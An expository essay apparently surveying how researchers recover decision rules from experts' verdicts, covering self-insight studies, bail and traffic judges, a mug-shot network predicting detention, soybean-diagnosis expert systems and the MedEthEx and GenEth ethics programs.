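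Newell and Shanks count this as real self-insight in experts. Harries was more sceptical in *Judgement Analysis of Patient Management* (1995), a thesis covering the same research. Harries rejected the idea that the doctors knew their policies but couldn't put them into words, and suggested instead that they knew what they had looked at. In another part of the research, 30 doctors made decisions about patients whose details stayed hidden until the doctor revealed them. For the 19 doctors whose policies could be compared across tasks, the importance ratings they had given earlier correlated .65 with how often they revealed each item, but only .46 with the item's fitted weight.

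Harries noted that the doctors may instead have based both their ratings and their choice of what information to open on their idea of what ought to matter. Either way, asking them added little, because the record of what they opened matched the fitted weights about as well (.59) as their own ratings did (.55).

### Two imperfect reconstructions

All these comparisons treat the fitted equation as the truth about the judge. Rakow (2014), in *Self-insight research as (double) model recovery*, objects that the researcher's equation, fitted to the verdicts, and the judge's description of what they did are both reconstructions of the same unseen process. If they disagree, either could be wrong.

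Rakow used an artificial judge to show that regression can miss cues that a judge uses. The artificial judge was a formula that used seven cues to estimate the probability that a university would offer an applicant a place. When he analysed its estimates with the same linear regression that he used for human judges, only five of the cues were statistically reliable. A person who had followed the formula exactly, and truthfully reported using seven cues, would have seemed to exaggerate the number, as researchers often accuse human judges of doing.

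The judge's reconstruction can also fail because the question doesn't fit how the judge decides. Rakow and colleagues asked mental health practitioners which of several kinds of procedure best described how they assessed people seeking help. Some descriptions resembled a balance sheet, and others a trouble-shooting guide, in which one answer determines what to ask next. Many chose descriptions in which what they looked at depended on what they had already found. Someone who works this way cannot accurately divide 100 points among the cues. Psychologist D, who required at least two of three scales to be high, would have had the same difficulty.

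Asking people about their criteria in a more suitable way can change the result. Newell and Shanks cite a study that used structured interviews to draw out flight instructors' policies. For 12 of the 19 instructors, the policy they described predicted their judgments better than the fitted weights did, the reverse of what Reilly and Doherty found with students.

Rakow's argument doesn't show that judges always know their own criteria and that the equations are wrong whenever the two differ. Harries tested whether the doctors only appeared to overrate some cues because the linear model was too simple, and rejected that explanation. A mismatch between judges' accounts and a model doesn't establish whether the judges lack self-knowledge until someone tests the model and the method of questioning separately.

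### Choosing homes and films

Each participant in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) made 100 choices, each between two options described by the same nine attributes. Some chose between imaginary homes to rent, which differed in features such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. Others chose between real films, rated on qualities such as plot and dialogue, and later had to watch the trailer for one they had picked.

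Earlier studies had assumed that everyone used a full weighted sum. The researchers also allowed for three ways of simplifying the choice: deciding by a single attribute, giving equal weight to every attribute considered, and noticing only which option was better on an attribute and not by how much. The combinations gave six possible methods. To check that the analysis could tell them apart, the researchers ran a planted-rule test on simulated choosers whose weights and methods they knew. Only 40% of the human participants used the full weighted sum.

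Afterwards, participants reported how much they had cared about each attribute. They also read a plain description of each simplification and rated how well it matched what they had done, so this part of the test relied partly on recognition.

| | Homes, first study | Homes, second study | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average correlation between reported and fitted weights | .80 | .86 | .57 |
| The same, leaving out people who used one attribute | .75 | .82 | .52 |
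| Participants who identified their whole method | 35% | 36% | 47% |

Guessing would identify the whole method about 17% of the time. People therefore knew a good deal about their methods, but most still got some part wrong. They knew their weights much better than specialists expected. When Morris and colleagues described the homes task to 147 decision scientists, they predicted an average correlation of .44 for the weights, and only three predicted one as high as .80.

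The study also compared participants with outsiders, as Nisbett and Wilson had demanded. Observers saw all of one participant's choices and earned money for describing that person's weights and method accurately. On average, the observers' estimates of the weights correlated less closely with the fitted weights than the participants' own reports did, by .17 for homes and .25 for films. The participants evidently had information that the observers lacked. It may have come from introspection, or from something else they knew about themselves, such as a long-standing dislike of small homes.

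These results are much better than the doctors', but the task made self-knowledge easier because a table listed the attributes by name and participants were told to pay attention to how they were choosing. The study shows that people can often report how they weigh cues that somebody has already named, but not that a chick sexer could name the contour she relies on. The accuracy of these reports also ranged from near perfect to worse than chance. No measured trait reliably predicted it, including how much insight people thought they had, so researchers can't identify the people whose reports are accurate by asking them how well they know themselves.

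### When a judge's agreement is evidence

Suppose a researcher shows a judge an extracted rule and she says that it is hers. How much this is worth depends on whether she would have said the same about a false rule:

P(she accepts the rule | it is hers) / P(she accepts the rule | it is not hers)

If the ratio is 1, her agreement provides no evidence. The doctors' results allow a rough estimate of the ratio. They picked their own fitted policy 48% of the time. Each doctor made three picks, which leaves an average of 2.52 picks for the 11 other charts, or about 23% for each. The ratio is .48 / .23, or about 2.1. If the researcher had thought a chart had a 50% chance of being the doctor's own, seeing the doctor pick it would raise that to about 68%. The pick is some evidence, but too weak to rely on alone.

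A researcher who shows judges only one rule can't estimate this ratio, and people readily accept a plausible falsehood. Nisbett and Wilson describe a 1931 experiment in which Norman Maier asked people to tie together two hanging cords that were too far apart to reach at once. The difficult solution was to tie a weight to one cord and swing it. Maier hinted at this by casually setting a cord in motion, and people typically found the solution within 45 seconds. Some had earlier seen him twirl a weight on a cord, which he had established was no help. Everyone in this group credited the twirling and denied that the moving cord had helped. An array of rules should therefore include false ones that sound at least as reasonable as the extracted rule.

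Judges' accounts of their own criteria can agree with an equation fitted to their ratings, and both can still be wrong. Nisbett and Wilson showed students an interview with a teacher who behaved either warmly or coldly. Most of those who saw the cold version found his appearance, accent and mannerisms irritating, and said these had made them like him less. But these features were essentially the same in both versions, and the students' dislike of him had made the features seem irritating. A researcher who fitted an equation to the students' ratings would probably have found that a disagreeable accent predicted dislike, and the students would have confirmed it.

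A judge's agreement that a rule is hers is more informative when an outsider would not have guessed the rule. If a clinician says that high schizophrenia scores make her rate a patient as more psychotic, she may be repeating what she learned in training. Her agreement is harder to explain away if she picks, from several equally plausible rules, the one that gives more weight to an uneven profile. To test whether outsiders would have guessed it, colleagues who haven't seen her verdicts can try to pick her rule from the same list. The reasons that annotators write beside their labels need a similar check.

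Harries remarked that once an account has proved correct, it makes little practical difference whether the judge reached it by introspection or by inference. The difference matters more when the account is itself the test, because a judge who infers her rule from her own past verdicts may make the same mistake as a researcher who studies those verdicts. Knowing a rule also does not show that she was using it. *Better tests of consciousness are needed* (2014) points out that people may know what influences their decisions without that knowledge playing any part when they decide.

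Denials also need checking, because Nisbett and Wilson's account predicts that people will reject a true cause if it sounds absurd. The interviewers could have tested whether position mattered by putting a visibly better pair of stockings on the left and seeing which pair the shoppers chose. Asking the shoppers again would not have settled the question.

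## Rules and hidden cues in bail decisions

Bail hearings let researchers compare the criteria judges are supposed to use with the ones that affect their decisions. The Bail Act 1976 tells magistrates in England and Wales to consider, among other things, the seriousness of the alleged offence, the strength of the evidence, and the defendant's character, community ties and past record on bail. The psychologist Mandeep Dhami (2003) studied bail decisions in two London courts and concluded in *Psychological Models of Professional Decision Making* that the magistrates had relied on earlier decisions by the police, the prosecution and the previous bench.

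### Weighing everything or stopping early

Dhami compared two models. One is known as Franklin's rule, after Benjamin Franklin's advice to weigh pros against cons, and is a weighted sum like the ones psychologists had fitted to clinicians' ratings. Let *c*ᵢ be 1 if cue *i* points towards a punitive decision and 0 if it does not. The rule predicts a punitive decision when

*w*₁*c*₁ + *w*₂*c*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*c*ₙ ≥ *T*

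where each *w* is a weight and *T* is a threshold. Every cue counts, so a settled home and a clean record can make up for a serious charge. Dhami took this model to represent the principles of due process.

The other model, the matching heuristic, checks up to *k* cues in order. It predicts a punitive decision as soon as one cue points to it, and a lenient decision if none does. *On the complexity of traffic judges’ decisions* (Leiser and Schatzberg, 2008) describes how to build the model from past cases. For each cue, the researcher picks a "critical value", the one that more often went with punitive decisions. The researcher then ranks the cues by the share of cases with the critical value that ended in a punitive decision, tries every possible *k*, and keeps the one that correctly predicts the most past decisions.

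Suppose the two highest-ranked cues are, in order, whether the prosecution opposes bail and whether the previous bench kept the defendant in custody. If the prosecution does not oppose bail but the previous bench kept him in custody, the heuristic stops at the second cue and predicts a punitive decision, even if he has a job and a home and the charge is minor.

In both London courts, the heuristic predicted the magistrates' decisions better than Franklin's rule did. The magistrates followed earlier decisions, which Dhami described as "passing the buck". Those earlier decisions were not significantly related to the characteristics of the case, so the magistrates were not indirectly weighing those characteristics by following them.

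### The same verdicts from a weighted sum

It is tempting to conclude that the magistrates ran through a short list in their heads and stopped at the first bad sign. But the matching heuristic predicts a punitive decision whenever at least one of its first *k* cues points that way, which is to say whenever

*c*₁ + *c*₂ + … + *c*ₖ ≥ 1

This is also a weighted sum, with a weight of 1 on each of those cues, 0 on all the others, and a threshold of 1. A magistrate who considered every cue at once but gave most of them no weight would reach the same verdicts as one who stopped early. The order of the first *k* cues doesn't affect the verdicts either. Dhami's comparison therefore shows that the heuristic did better than one particular way of setting the weights. Like Hoffman's equations, the heuristic is paramorphic, so its success cannot show that the magistrates searched in sequence.

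Under both descriptions, though, the magistrates responded to the earlier decisions and to little else that Dhami recorded. A cue she did not record could undermine this finding. For example, something in the defendant's manner may have worried the police, the prosecutor and the bench. Researchers could test for this by giving magistrates case files that differ only in what the prosecution requests.

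### Traffic judges in Israel

Leiser and Schatzberg ran the same comparison on 639 case files from two traffic judges in a large Israeli town. They built the models from a random half of the cases, tested them on the other half, and repeated this 50 times. They combined fines, licence suspensions and prison terms into a single severity score and split it at the median, so guessing would be right half the time.

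They found that the winner depended on how the researcher set up the models. Arndt Bröder had already objected to an earlier version of Dhami's contest because the heuristic could choose how many cues to use while the weighted sum had to use them all. When Leiser and Schatzberg gave the weighted sum the same freedom, it needed fewer cues but predicted new cases no better. The choice of critical value mattered more. Dhami had used the value with the larger *number* of punitive decisions, and Leiser and Schatzberg give an invented example of what this can do:

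| | Severe punishment | Lighter punishment | Share punished severely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 men | 300 | 100 | 75% |
| 100 women | 90 | 10 | 90% |

More men than women received severe punishments, so the critical value is "male" and the extracted rule is "punish men severely", although this judge is harsher on women. Used alone, the rule agrees with the judge in 310 of the 500 cases (62%). The opposite rule, "punish women severely", correctly identifies which sex the judge treats more harshly, but it agrees in only 190 cases (38%) because it predicts leniency for all the men. The first rule misstates the judge's tendency but has higher agreement because the sample contains four times as many men as women.

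Choosing critical values by proportion instead raised the heuristic's accuracy on the traffic cases from 57% to 61%. The weighted sum was then only slightly more accurate, and the difference was not statistically significant. Here the heuristic used fewer than two cues on average, while the weighted sum used six to nine. Both models' accuracy was too close to guessing to reveal much about how the judges decided. Leiser and Schatzberg had no good way to find out how the judges weighed a fine against a suspension, so the severity score may have misrepresented the verdicts. Both judges declined to discuss how they reached their decisions.

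The two judges also differed in how strongly each cue was associated with severe punishment. Across eleven cues, the correlation between the two judges' strengths of association was practically zero (.07). A rule fitted to a whole court, like each of Dhami's, may therefore describe an average that none of the court's members follows.

### What a network learned from mug shots

All these models start from a list of cues that somebody thought to record. Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024), in *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, tried to discover the cues instead. They used 51,751 arrests in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, where judges must decide soon after an arrest whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. By law, the decision should depend on the risk that the defendant will flee or be arrested again. Judges detained about 23% of defendants.

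Ludwig and Mullainathan trained one model on the charge, the prior record, age and sex, and a neural network on nothing but the pixels of the mug shot. They measured accuracy by the chance that a randomly chosen detained defendant gets a higher predicted probability of detention than a randomly chosen released one. Guessing scores .5. The two models together scored .780 and the mug-shot network alone .625, so by this measure the face accounted for

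(.625 − .5) / (.780 − .5) = 44.6%

of what the models could predict. On another common measure the share was about a quarter. Judges detained defendants in the top quarter of the network's predictions 20.4 percentage points more often than those in the bottom quarter. The difference between people arrested for violent and for non-violent offences was only 4.8 points.

The network's predictions varied with some familiar features, namely the defendant's sex, age and skin tone, and how attractive, competent, dominant and trustworthy the defendant looked to people who rated the photographs. But these features explained only about 22% of the variation in the predictions, and controlling for them barely weakened the link between the predictions and the judges' decisions. Most people also could not see what the network had picked up. When they were shown pairs of real mug shots and paid for correct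 answers, they correctly identified the defendant the judge had detained in 51.4% of cases.

### Morphing faces

At this point, as Ludwig and Mullainathan put it, they had replaced one black box with another. A common way to look inside an image network is a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that most affect the output. They tried one on a network that predicted age, and the map highlighted almost the whole face. Even a more selective map would not have shown how the highlighted areas had to change to alter the prediction.

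Instead they changed the faces. They first trained a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces synthetic images while another tries to tell them from real ones, until the first could produce convincing mug shots. It makes each face from a list of numbers *z*. If *G*(*z*) is the resulting face and *m* is the predicted probability of detention, each step of the morphing is, in outline,

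*z*(new) = *z* + *ε* ∇*m*(*G*(*z*))

The gradient ∇*m* is the direction in which a small change to *z* raises the prediction fastest, and *ε* sets the step size. After many steps, there are two similar faces with very different predictions, such as 13% and 41%. Changing the pixels directly would also raise the prediction, but the picture would soon stop looking like a face.

Two real photographs differ in many ways, most of them irrelevant to the judge. A morphed pair differs mainly in features that affect the network's prediction, so far fewer irrelevant differences can mislead a viewer. However, morphing is a counterfactual test of the network, not of the judge, because no judge ruled on the morphed faces.

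To avoid reading their own ideas into the pairs of faces, the researchers asked 54 online participants to interpret them. Each participant saw 50 pairs, chose which face was more likely to belong to a detained defendant, and got feedback after every answer. Their accuracy started close to chance and reached 67% after 30 pairs. They then described the differences in their own words. Nearly 40% said the faces with a lower predicted chance of detention looked tidier, cleaner or better shaved, which the researchers called being "well-groomed".

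To find a second feature, Ludwig and Mullainathan trained a new network on pairs of detained and released defendants with matching scores for grooming and skin tone, so that neither trait could help it predict detention. When they morphed faces with this network and showed them to 52 new participants, about 22% described a wider, rounder or fuller face. Heavy-faced defendants, as the researchers called them, had a lower predicted chance of detention.

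The researchers had first tested the procedure on age. They morphed faces to look older, told participants only that the pairs differed in some hidden way, and found that 81.5% of the descriptions mentioned age or hair colour. This check resembles a planted-rule test and has the same weakness, since everyone can see and name age. The procedure cannot reveal a criterion people have no concept for, or anything the image generator cannot draw.

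### How much the names explain

Separate participants rated the real mug shots for grooming and heaviness, so the researchers could check whether these features were related to the network's predictions and to the judges' decisions. The table shows how much variation each set of features explains.

| | Network's predictions | Judges' decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Well-groomed | 2.5% | 0.2% |
| Heavy-faced | 3.8% | 0.4% |
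| Both new features | 6.0% | 0.6% |
| Features known from earlier research | 22.0% | 1.6% |
| Known features, both new features and people's guesses | 27.3% | 2.2% |
| The network's prediction alone | – | 3.3% |

The figures for the judges are small partly because their decisions are hard to predict from anything on record. The two models together explained only 11% of the variation. Small shares can still matter in practice. Judges detained the worst-groomed quarter of defendants 5.5 percentage points more often than the best-groomed quarter, and the thinnest-faced quarter 7 points more often than the heaviest-faced. Both gaps are larger than the one between defendants facing violent and non-violent charges. Ludwig and Mullainathan also found similar results in 19,009 cases they had set aside until the journal accepted their article.

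"Detain the unkempt and the thin-faced" is a poor summary of the network, though. The features named so far leave nearly three quarters of the variation in its predictions unexplained. Some of that must be error, but not all of it, since adding the network's prediction to the full list of features raises the share of the judges' decisions explained from 2.2% to 3.9%. Two people rating the same photograph for grooming agreed only weakly (a correlation of .14), so the named features may explain somewhat more of the variation than measured, even though the ratings were averaged.

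### Do judges respond to grooming?

Grooming could correlate with detention even if no judge cared about grooming. Ludwig and Mullainathan considered several other explanations, including drug use, mental illness, poverty, and the possibility that a full face looks babyish. Grooming and facial fullness still predicted detention after they controlled for each of these. But except for arrests for drug offences, the controls were based on ratings by people who looked at the same photographs. A judge might have heard from a lawyer that the defendant was homeless, which ratings of a mug shot can't reliably capture.

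They also ran an experiment in which online participants acted as judges, choosing which of two synthetic defendants to detain. They randomly assigned the defendants' charges and criminal records, and randomly morphed their faces to look more or less well-groomed, or more or less heavy. Participants were harsher on defendants with worse records, but also on those who looked less well-groomed or less heavy-faced. The effects of grooming and heaviness were equivalent to raising a defendant's predicted risk of rearrest by 4 and 6 percentile points, respectively.

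This experiment is the best evidence that the features can affect decisions directly. The researchers assigned the features at random, so nothing about the defendant's life could explain the result, although the morphing may also have changed some other aspect of appearance. The participants were not judges, however, and had little information besides a face and a short record.

A separate question is whether people who work in the courts know about the criterion. When fifteen staff at a public defender's office and a legal aid society explained how they thought judges decided, none mentioned any aspect of appearance except race. They then predicted decisions from pairs of mug shots. Their guesses explained 1.65% of the variation in decisions across 360 cases, and the network's predictions explained 1.66%. Together they explained 3.38%, close to the sum, so the staff and the network seem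 to have been responding to different features. After seeing the photographs, a few of the staff mentioned grooming and one mentioned something like heaviness. But the researchers did not ask any judges, who may know that a dishevelled defendant makes a bad impression on them.

The study's definition of detention raises a further difficulty. A defendant counted as released if the judge let him go without bail or if he paid bail within three days, so a defendant whom the judge was willing to release but who could not raise the money counted as detained. If poorer people also look less well-groomed in their mug shots, a network trained on these records would learn to predict detention from grooming even if every judge ignored grooming. Ludwig and Mullainathan's control for how poor the defendant looked only partly addresses this.

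Dhami's findings on magistrates suggest another explanation. The Mecklenburg data did not include what the police or prosecutors told the judge. If prosecutors oppose release more often for unkempt defendants and judges follow the prosecutors, the judges' decisions will vary with grooming even though only the prosecutors are responding to it.

Most plausibly, grooming is both a tacit criterion and a stand-in for other facts about the defendant. People asked to play the judge react to it, and it would be surprising if trained judges did not react at all. But a mug shot also reflects a defendant's money, housing and condition at arrest, which the judge may learn about in other ways. Nobody knows how much of the 5.5 points comes from each. Ludwig and Mullainathan suggest a field experiment that could separate the two by helping some defendants with their appearance before the hearing. A heavy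 face would be harder to change, though the researchers also mention altering the video feed in courts where defendants appear on a screen.

### Accurate and indefensible

Suppose that further tests confirmed that judges do respond directly to a defendant's face. They might still have a defence if faces were a good guide to risk. Ludwig and Mullainathan estimated how good a guide they would need to be. A one-unit rise in a defendant's predicted risk of rearrest went with a rise of .6103 in the chance of detention, and a one-unit rise in the mug-shot prediction with a rise of .6963. If judges used the face only as a sign of risk, a one-unit rise in the mug-shot prediction would have to mean

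.6963 / .6103 = 1.14

units of extra risk. Among released defendants it meant only .61. Nobody can observe how many of the detained would have been arrested again, but the figure for them would have to be 2.88, nearly five times as high, to bring the overall average up to 1.14. If the police are also quicker to arrest people with such faces, the true link between face and crime is weaker still. Ludwig and Mullainathan tentatively concluded that the network had mostly found mistakes by the judges.

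So the procedure may have worked as intended and recovered a criterion that no legislature would write into a bail law. Deference to the police and prosecution is easier to excuse, because they may know things that the magistrates do not. But the law gives the decision to the court so that somebody will consider the case afresh. If each bench follows the one before, the first decision can settle the case without anyone having considered it afresh.

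A starker example is Judge A, one of Leiser and Schatzberg's traffic judges. Judge A severely punished 45% of Jewish and 46% of Arab defendants who came to court, but 49% of Jewish and 89% of Arab defendants who stayed away. The last figure comes from only about 28 cases, and the researchers tried several sets of cues before settling on this one, so the pattern needs confirming on new cases. Still, of all the cues they examined, the combination of being Arab and staying away most reliably went with a severe sentence from Judge A. If the pattern is real, a model that left it out would agree with Judge A less often but would be a fairer guide to sentencing. Whether a judge really uses a criterion and whether an AI system should copy it are therefore separate questions.

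## Rules induced from experts' verdicts in plant disease and medical ethics

In the 1970s, builders of expert systems struggled to get usable rules from specialists, even though these specialists, unlike the Israeli traffic judges, were happy to explain their decisions. An expert system is a program that stores a specialist's knowledge as if-then rules, applies them to give advice, and can show the user which rules it used. Its builder, called a knowledge engineer, interviewed the specialist and turned the answers into code. Feigenbaum (1977), in *The Art of Artificial Intelligence*, described this work as an art and called the transfer of knowledge from expert to machine "the bottleneck problem of applied artificial intelligence".

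Interviews were slow, partly because the engineer often didn't know the specialist's vocabulary and the specialist didn't know what the program needed. Michie (1985), in *Current Developments in Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems*, thought builders could have tolerated the slowness, but tests at his Edinburgh laboratory suggested that the more complex a skill was, the smaller the share of it experts could put into words. After nearly ten years of knowledge engineering, he estimated that at most ten systems were earning money.

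Michie noticed that experts usually train apprentices with well-chosen examples rather than by reciting rules. A program could learn the same way if an expert decided a set of cases and an induction algorithm searched for rules that reproduced the decisions. The algorithm produces explicit rules, whereas Craven and Shavlik had to extract rules from their networks afterwards. The expert still has to name the cues. Michie believed that experts had no trouble with this, although they commonly named some that proved redundant.

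### Soybean diseases

*Knowledge Acquisition by Encoding Expert Rules versus Computer Induction from Examples* (Michalski and Chilausky 1980, reprinted 1999) compares two ways of producing rules for diagnosing soybean diseases. Michalski and Chilausky described diseased plants by 35 cues, such as the month, the rainfall and the state of the leaves. They used 290 cases for training and 340 for testing, covering 15 diseases. They wrote one set of rules from what the plant pathologist Barry Jacobsen told them. A program called AQ11 induced the other set from the training cases and their diagnoses.

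Michalski, Davis and colleagues (1983), in *A Computer-Based Advisory System for Diagnosing Soybean Diseases in Illinois*, explain how the expert's rules worked. Each rule divided the signs of a disease into significant and confirmatory ones, and the program scored a plant as

0.8 × (average for significant signs) + 0.2 × (average for confirmatory signs).

For powdery mildew, the significant signs were onset in August or September, abnormal leaves, and mildew on the upper surface of the leaf. The confirmatory signs were low rainfall and a temperature at or above normal. A plant with every sign except low rainfall scored 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. The program named the disease with the highest score and listed any others that scored within 0.2 of it.

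| Result on 340 test cases | Expert's rules | Induced rules |
|---|---|---|
| Right disease ranked first | 71.8% | 97.6% |
| Right disease somewhere on the list | 96.9% | 100% |
| No diagnosis | 2.1% | 0% |
| Average number of diseases listed | 2.90 | 2.64 |

The "right" disease was the one a plant pathologist had diagnosed. According to *Simple data mining examples and datasets* (Chakrabarti, 2009), the researchers interviewed this same pathologist. If so, the rules he stated ranked his own diagnosis first less than three quarters of the time, which looks like strong evidence that he knew more than he could put into words.

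But his rules nearly always listed the right disease and failed mostly at ranking the candidates, so he had apparently named useful signs. The ranking depended on the 0.8, the 0.2 and the averaging, which the researchers chose. The fault may therefore lie in how they translated his knowledge into rules, as it may with Hoffman's equation for Psychologist D.

Michie's account of the project gives different figures. On 376 test cases covering 19 diseases, Jacobsen's rules were 83% accurate and the induced rules over 99%. Jacobsen then revised his rules with the computer's help and raised their accuracy to 93%. If he was correcting mistakes on the same test cases, that figure overstates how well the revised rules would do on new ones. Still, he could evidently state a good deal more of what he knew once he had seen where his first rules went wrong.

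The induced rules also had some help. Chakrabarti notes that the researchers picked training cases that were very different from one another. Ben-David and Mandel (1995) point out in *Classification Accuracy* that AQ11 already contained knowledge derived from experts, so the study compared an expert's rules with those of a program that had also learned from experts.

Ben-David and Mandel ran a test without this problem. They asked students to grade 100 imaginary lecturers based on four attributes and then to write rules that would reproduce the grades. Only 14 students completed the rules to their own satisfaction, and most of them needed more than an hour. The researchers trained a neural network on 70% of each student's grades and used it to predict the rest. Its average squared error was 0.319, compared with 1.269 for the students' rules, and it was more accurate than the rules for all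 14 students. On the five-step grading scale, the network was typically off by about half a step and the rules by more than a full step. However, the students were not experts, and nobody helped them revise their first drafts, whereas Jacobsen had revised his.

### Whether the induced rules were the pathologist's

None of this shows that Jacobsen had been using the induced rules without knowing it. The induced rule for purple seed stain has two alternative sets of conditions, and only one includes purple seeds. The other requires only normal leaves, abnormal seeds and seeds of normal size, so a plant can satisfy it without any purple. This presumably worked because few of the other diseases in the collection produced that combination. The rule is a good way to tell the 15 diseases apart, but a pathologist probably doesn't recognise purple seed stain that way.

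The two sets of rules also contradicted each other. In 1991, Marion Edwards of the University of Buckingham compared them with the publicly available soybean data, and Bloedorn (1992) circulated her notes in *Soybean data explanation*. For phyllosticta leaf spot, the expert's rule required normal or high rainfall, while the induced rule required normal or low rainfall. The ten cases in the public data supported the induced rule, with low rainfall in four and normal rainfall in six. A second file, from Michalski's group, supported the expert's rule, with normal rainfall in nine cases and high rainfall in eight.

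Edwards tried making the rule and the data agree in each direction. The rule identified 50% of the cases of the disease either way. Accuracy could not tell her whether wet weather or dry weather went with the disease, and the induced rule's answer may be an artifact of a few records. (She could not reproduce the published results from the public data, which seem to be a variant of the original.)

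Michie reports that Jacobsen eventually adopted the machine's rules in place of his own as reference material. Chakrabarti repeats the story with the word "allegedly". If the story is true, it shows that an expert can understand induced rules and prefer them to his own. But the machine's rules were more accurate, which gave Jacobsen reason to prefer them whether or not he recognised any of his own thinking in them.

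### Scoring a refusal of treatment

Whether a plant has a disease doesn't depend on what the pathologist thinks, but it is much less clear what, apart from people's considered judgments, could make an ethical rule correct. In *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006) applied induction to ethics with a program called MedEthEx. They started from W. D. Ross's theory that people have several duties, any of which a stronger duty can override. Ross relied on intuition to decide which duty is stronger in a given case. The researchers hoped to find a rule behind those intuitions by going back and forth between cases and principles, a procedure philosophers call reflective equilibrium.

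They chose a single dilemma, in which a competent adult patient has refused a treatment that a health professional recommended. The professional must decide whether to accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. Forcing the treatment is not an option.

The three duties were to prevent harm (nonmaleficence), to improve the patient's life (beneficence), and to respect the patient's autonomy. The researchers scored each action on each duty from −2 for a serious violation to +2 for the greatest satisfaction. On autonomy, accepting a refusal scored +2 if the decision was fully autonomous and +1 if it wasn't, and trying again always scored −1. The verdicts came from a book by the bioethicists Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock and from the project's own ethicist.

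For training, the researchers subtracted the worse action's scores from the better action's. In one case, a patient refuses an antibiotic on religious grounds, although he will probably die without it. Accepting his refusal scores −2, −2 and +2, and trying again to persuade him scores +2, +2 and −1. Accepting is the better action, so the differences are −4, −4 and +3.

| Training case | Better action | Harm | Benefit | Autonomy |
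|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses a life-saving antibiotic on religious grounds | Accept | −4 | −4 | +3 |
| Refuses a drug for minor symptoms because of a false rumour | Accept | 0 | −2 | +2 |
| Refuses chemotherapy because he is convinced he has no cancer | Try again | +2 | +2 | −2 |
| Refuses simple facial surgery because of depression | Try again | 0 | +4 | −2 |

Reversing each case gave a negative example. The program then used inductive logic programming, which searches for logical rules that hold for every positive example and for no negative one. It found four clauses. An action is better than the alternative if the differences meet at least one of them:

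- autonomy ≥ 3
- harm ≥ −1, benefit ≥ −3 and autonomy ≥ −1
- harm ≥ 1 and autonomy ≥ −2
- benefit ≥ 3 and autonomy ≥ −2

Under this principle, the professional should try again if the refusal is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either allow any harm or forgo a large benefit. Otherwise, the professional should accept it. The scoring system allows 18 cases, and the researchers report that the principle is right about all of them, including the 14 it wasn't trained on.

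Twelve of those 14 cases, however, need almost no learning. They follow from the four training cases if we assume that greater harm or a greater lost benefit never weakens the case for trying again, and that a more autonomous refusal never strengthens it. In one training case, the professional should accept a fully autonomous refusal even though the patient will die, so he should accept every other fully autonomous refusal as well. Similar reasoning from the other three training cases settles all but two of the remaining cases. In those two, the refusal is not fully autonomous, and there is harm to prevent but no benefit at stake.

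Anderson and colleagues thought the principle supported Ross's view that the duty not to harm outweighs the duty to do good. But a rule that weighs the two duties equally also fits all four training cases. Under this rule, harm and lost benefit are each scored from 0 to 2, and a health worker should try again with a patient who isn't fully autonomous if the scores add up to 2 or more. The rule differs from MedEthEx's in only one of the 18 cases, where accepting the patient's decision would allow some harm and forgo no benefit. The training data didn't settle that case, and MedEthEx's answer came from a built-in preference for clauses that restrict as few duties as possible. If the ethicist agreed with that answer, her verdict on that case is the evidence for Ross's view.

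The scale matters as much as the search. Earlier work on the project had proved that fixed weights on the duties could not reproduce the verdicts. Two of the training cases are enough to show why. Let *n*, *b* and *a* be the weights on harm, benefit and autonomy:

Antibiotic: 3*a* > 4*n* + 4*b*, so *n* + *b* < 0.75*a*

Chemotherapy: 2*n* + 2*b* > 2*a*, so *n* + *b* > *a*

They cannot both be true. But if the researchers had scored acceptance of a fully autonomous refusal as +7 instead of +2, weights of 1.1, 0.6 and 1 would have given the right verdict in all 18 cases. Whether the ethicists' judgment looks like a weighted sum therefore depends on the numbers chosen to represent degrees of autonomy, just as rescaling the financial ratios changed Goldberg's result for the loan officers.

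### A search that adds duties as it goes

*GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) describes a successor that works in any domain and does not start with a list of duties. An ethicist enters a case, says which action is better, and names the features that matter. The program infers whether each feature should be increased or reduced.

One of its dilemmas is whether a car should take control from its driver. In the first case, the driver moves into a clear lane to avoid an object, and the car should not take control. The two actions differ only in respect for the driver's autonomy, so the differences for collision, lane-keeping and autonomy are 0, 0 and 2. The program begins with a clause that sets all three minimums at −2, low enough for every case to pass. That wrongly accepts the reversed case, 0, 0, −2. Raising the minimum for autonomy to −1 excludes the reversed case and still accepts the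 original.

In the second case, the driver is drifting in and out of his lane with nothing ahead, and the car should take over. The differences are 0, 2 and −2. The existing clause would give the wrong answer, so the program also raises the minimum for lane-keeping to −1. This excludes the reversed case but does not cover the new one, so the program adds a second clause requiring lane-keeping to be at least 1. Each further case can tighten a clause or add another.

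After six cases the principle had five clauses. Under one, an action is better if it keeps the car in its lane more than the alternative does. Under another, an action is better if it prevents more harm to people. These clauses conflict when a driver swerves out of his lane to avoid a child and the car would steer him back. Taking control is better under the first clause and leaving him alone is better under the second, so the principle ranks each action above the other. Anderson and Anderson acknowledge that six cases cannot cover everything and expect more cases to refine the rule. This case would force a correction if someone thought to add it.

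### The test against five ethicists

Anderson and Anderson tested GenEth with what they call an Ethical Turing Test. Five ethicists answered 28 questions about four dilemmas: when to remind a patient to take medication, whether to accept a refusal of treatment, what to do in a search and rescue, and when a car should take control. Their answers matched the program's 123 times out of 140, or 88%. On every question, most of the ethicists gave the same answer as the program.

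One of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed with the program every time. Without her answers the figure is 95 out of 112, or 85%. About 60% of the questions were also training cases, on which the program was bound to return the verdict the project had supplied. Another ethicist's agreement with those answers shows that the ethicists agree with each other, but not that the rule works on new cases. The ethicists disagreed with the program most about refusals of treatment, the dilemma for which MedEthEx had found its principle.

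Anderson and Anderson believe, probably correctly, that they could raise the agreement by rewording the questions to bring out the ethical features more clearly. But an ethicist who reads a plain description has to decide for herself what matters in it. With the reworded questions she would have less to decide, so they would be a better test of the rule but a worse test of the coding.

### The judgment that goes into the scores

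These systems are most open to criticism for how people coded the cases. People chose MedEthEx's three duties and scored every action on them, so the program could only learn how to combine those scores. A good doctor may also respond to whether the patient's family is exhausted, or whether he has been lied to before, but the learned clauses could not include those factors.

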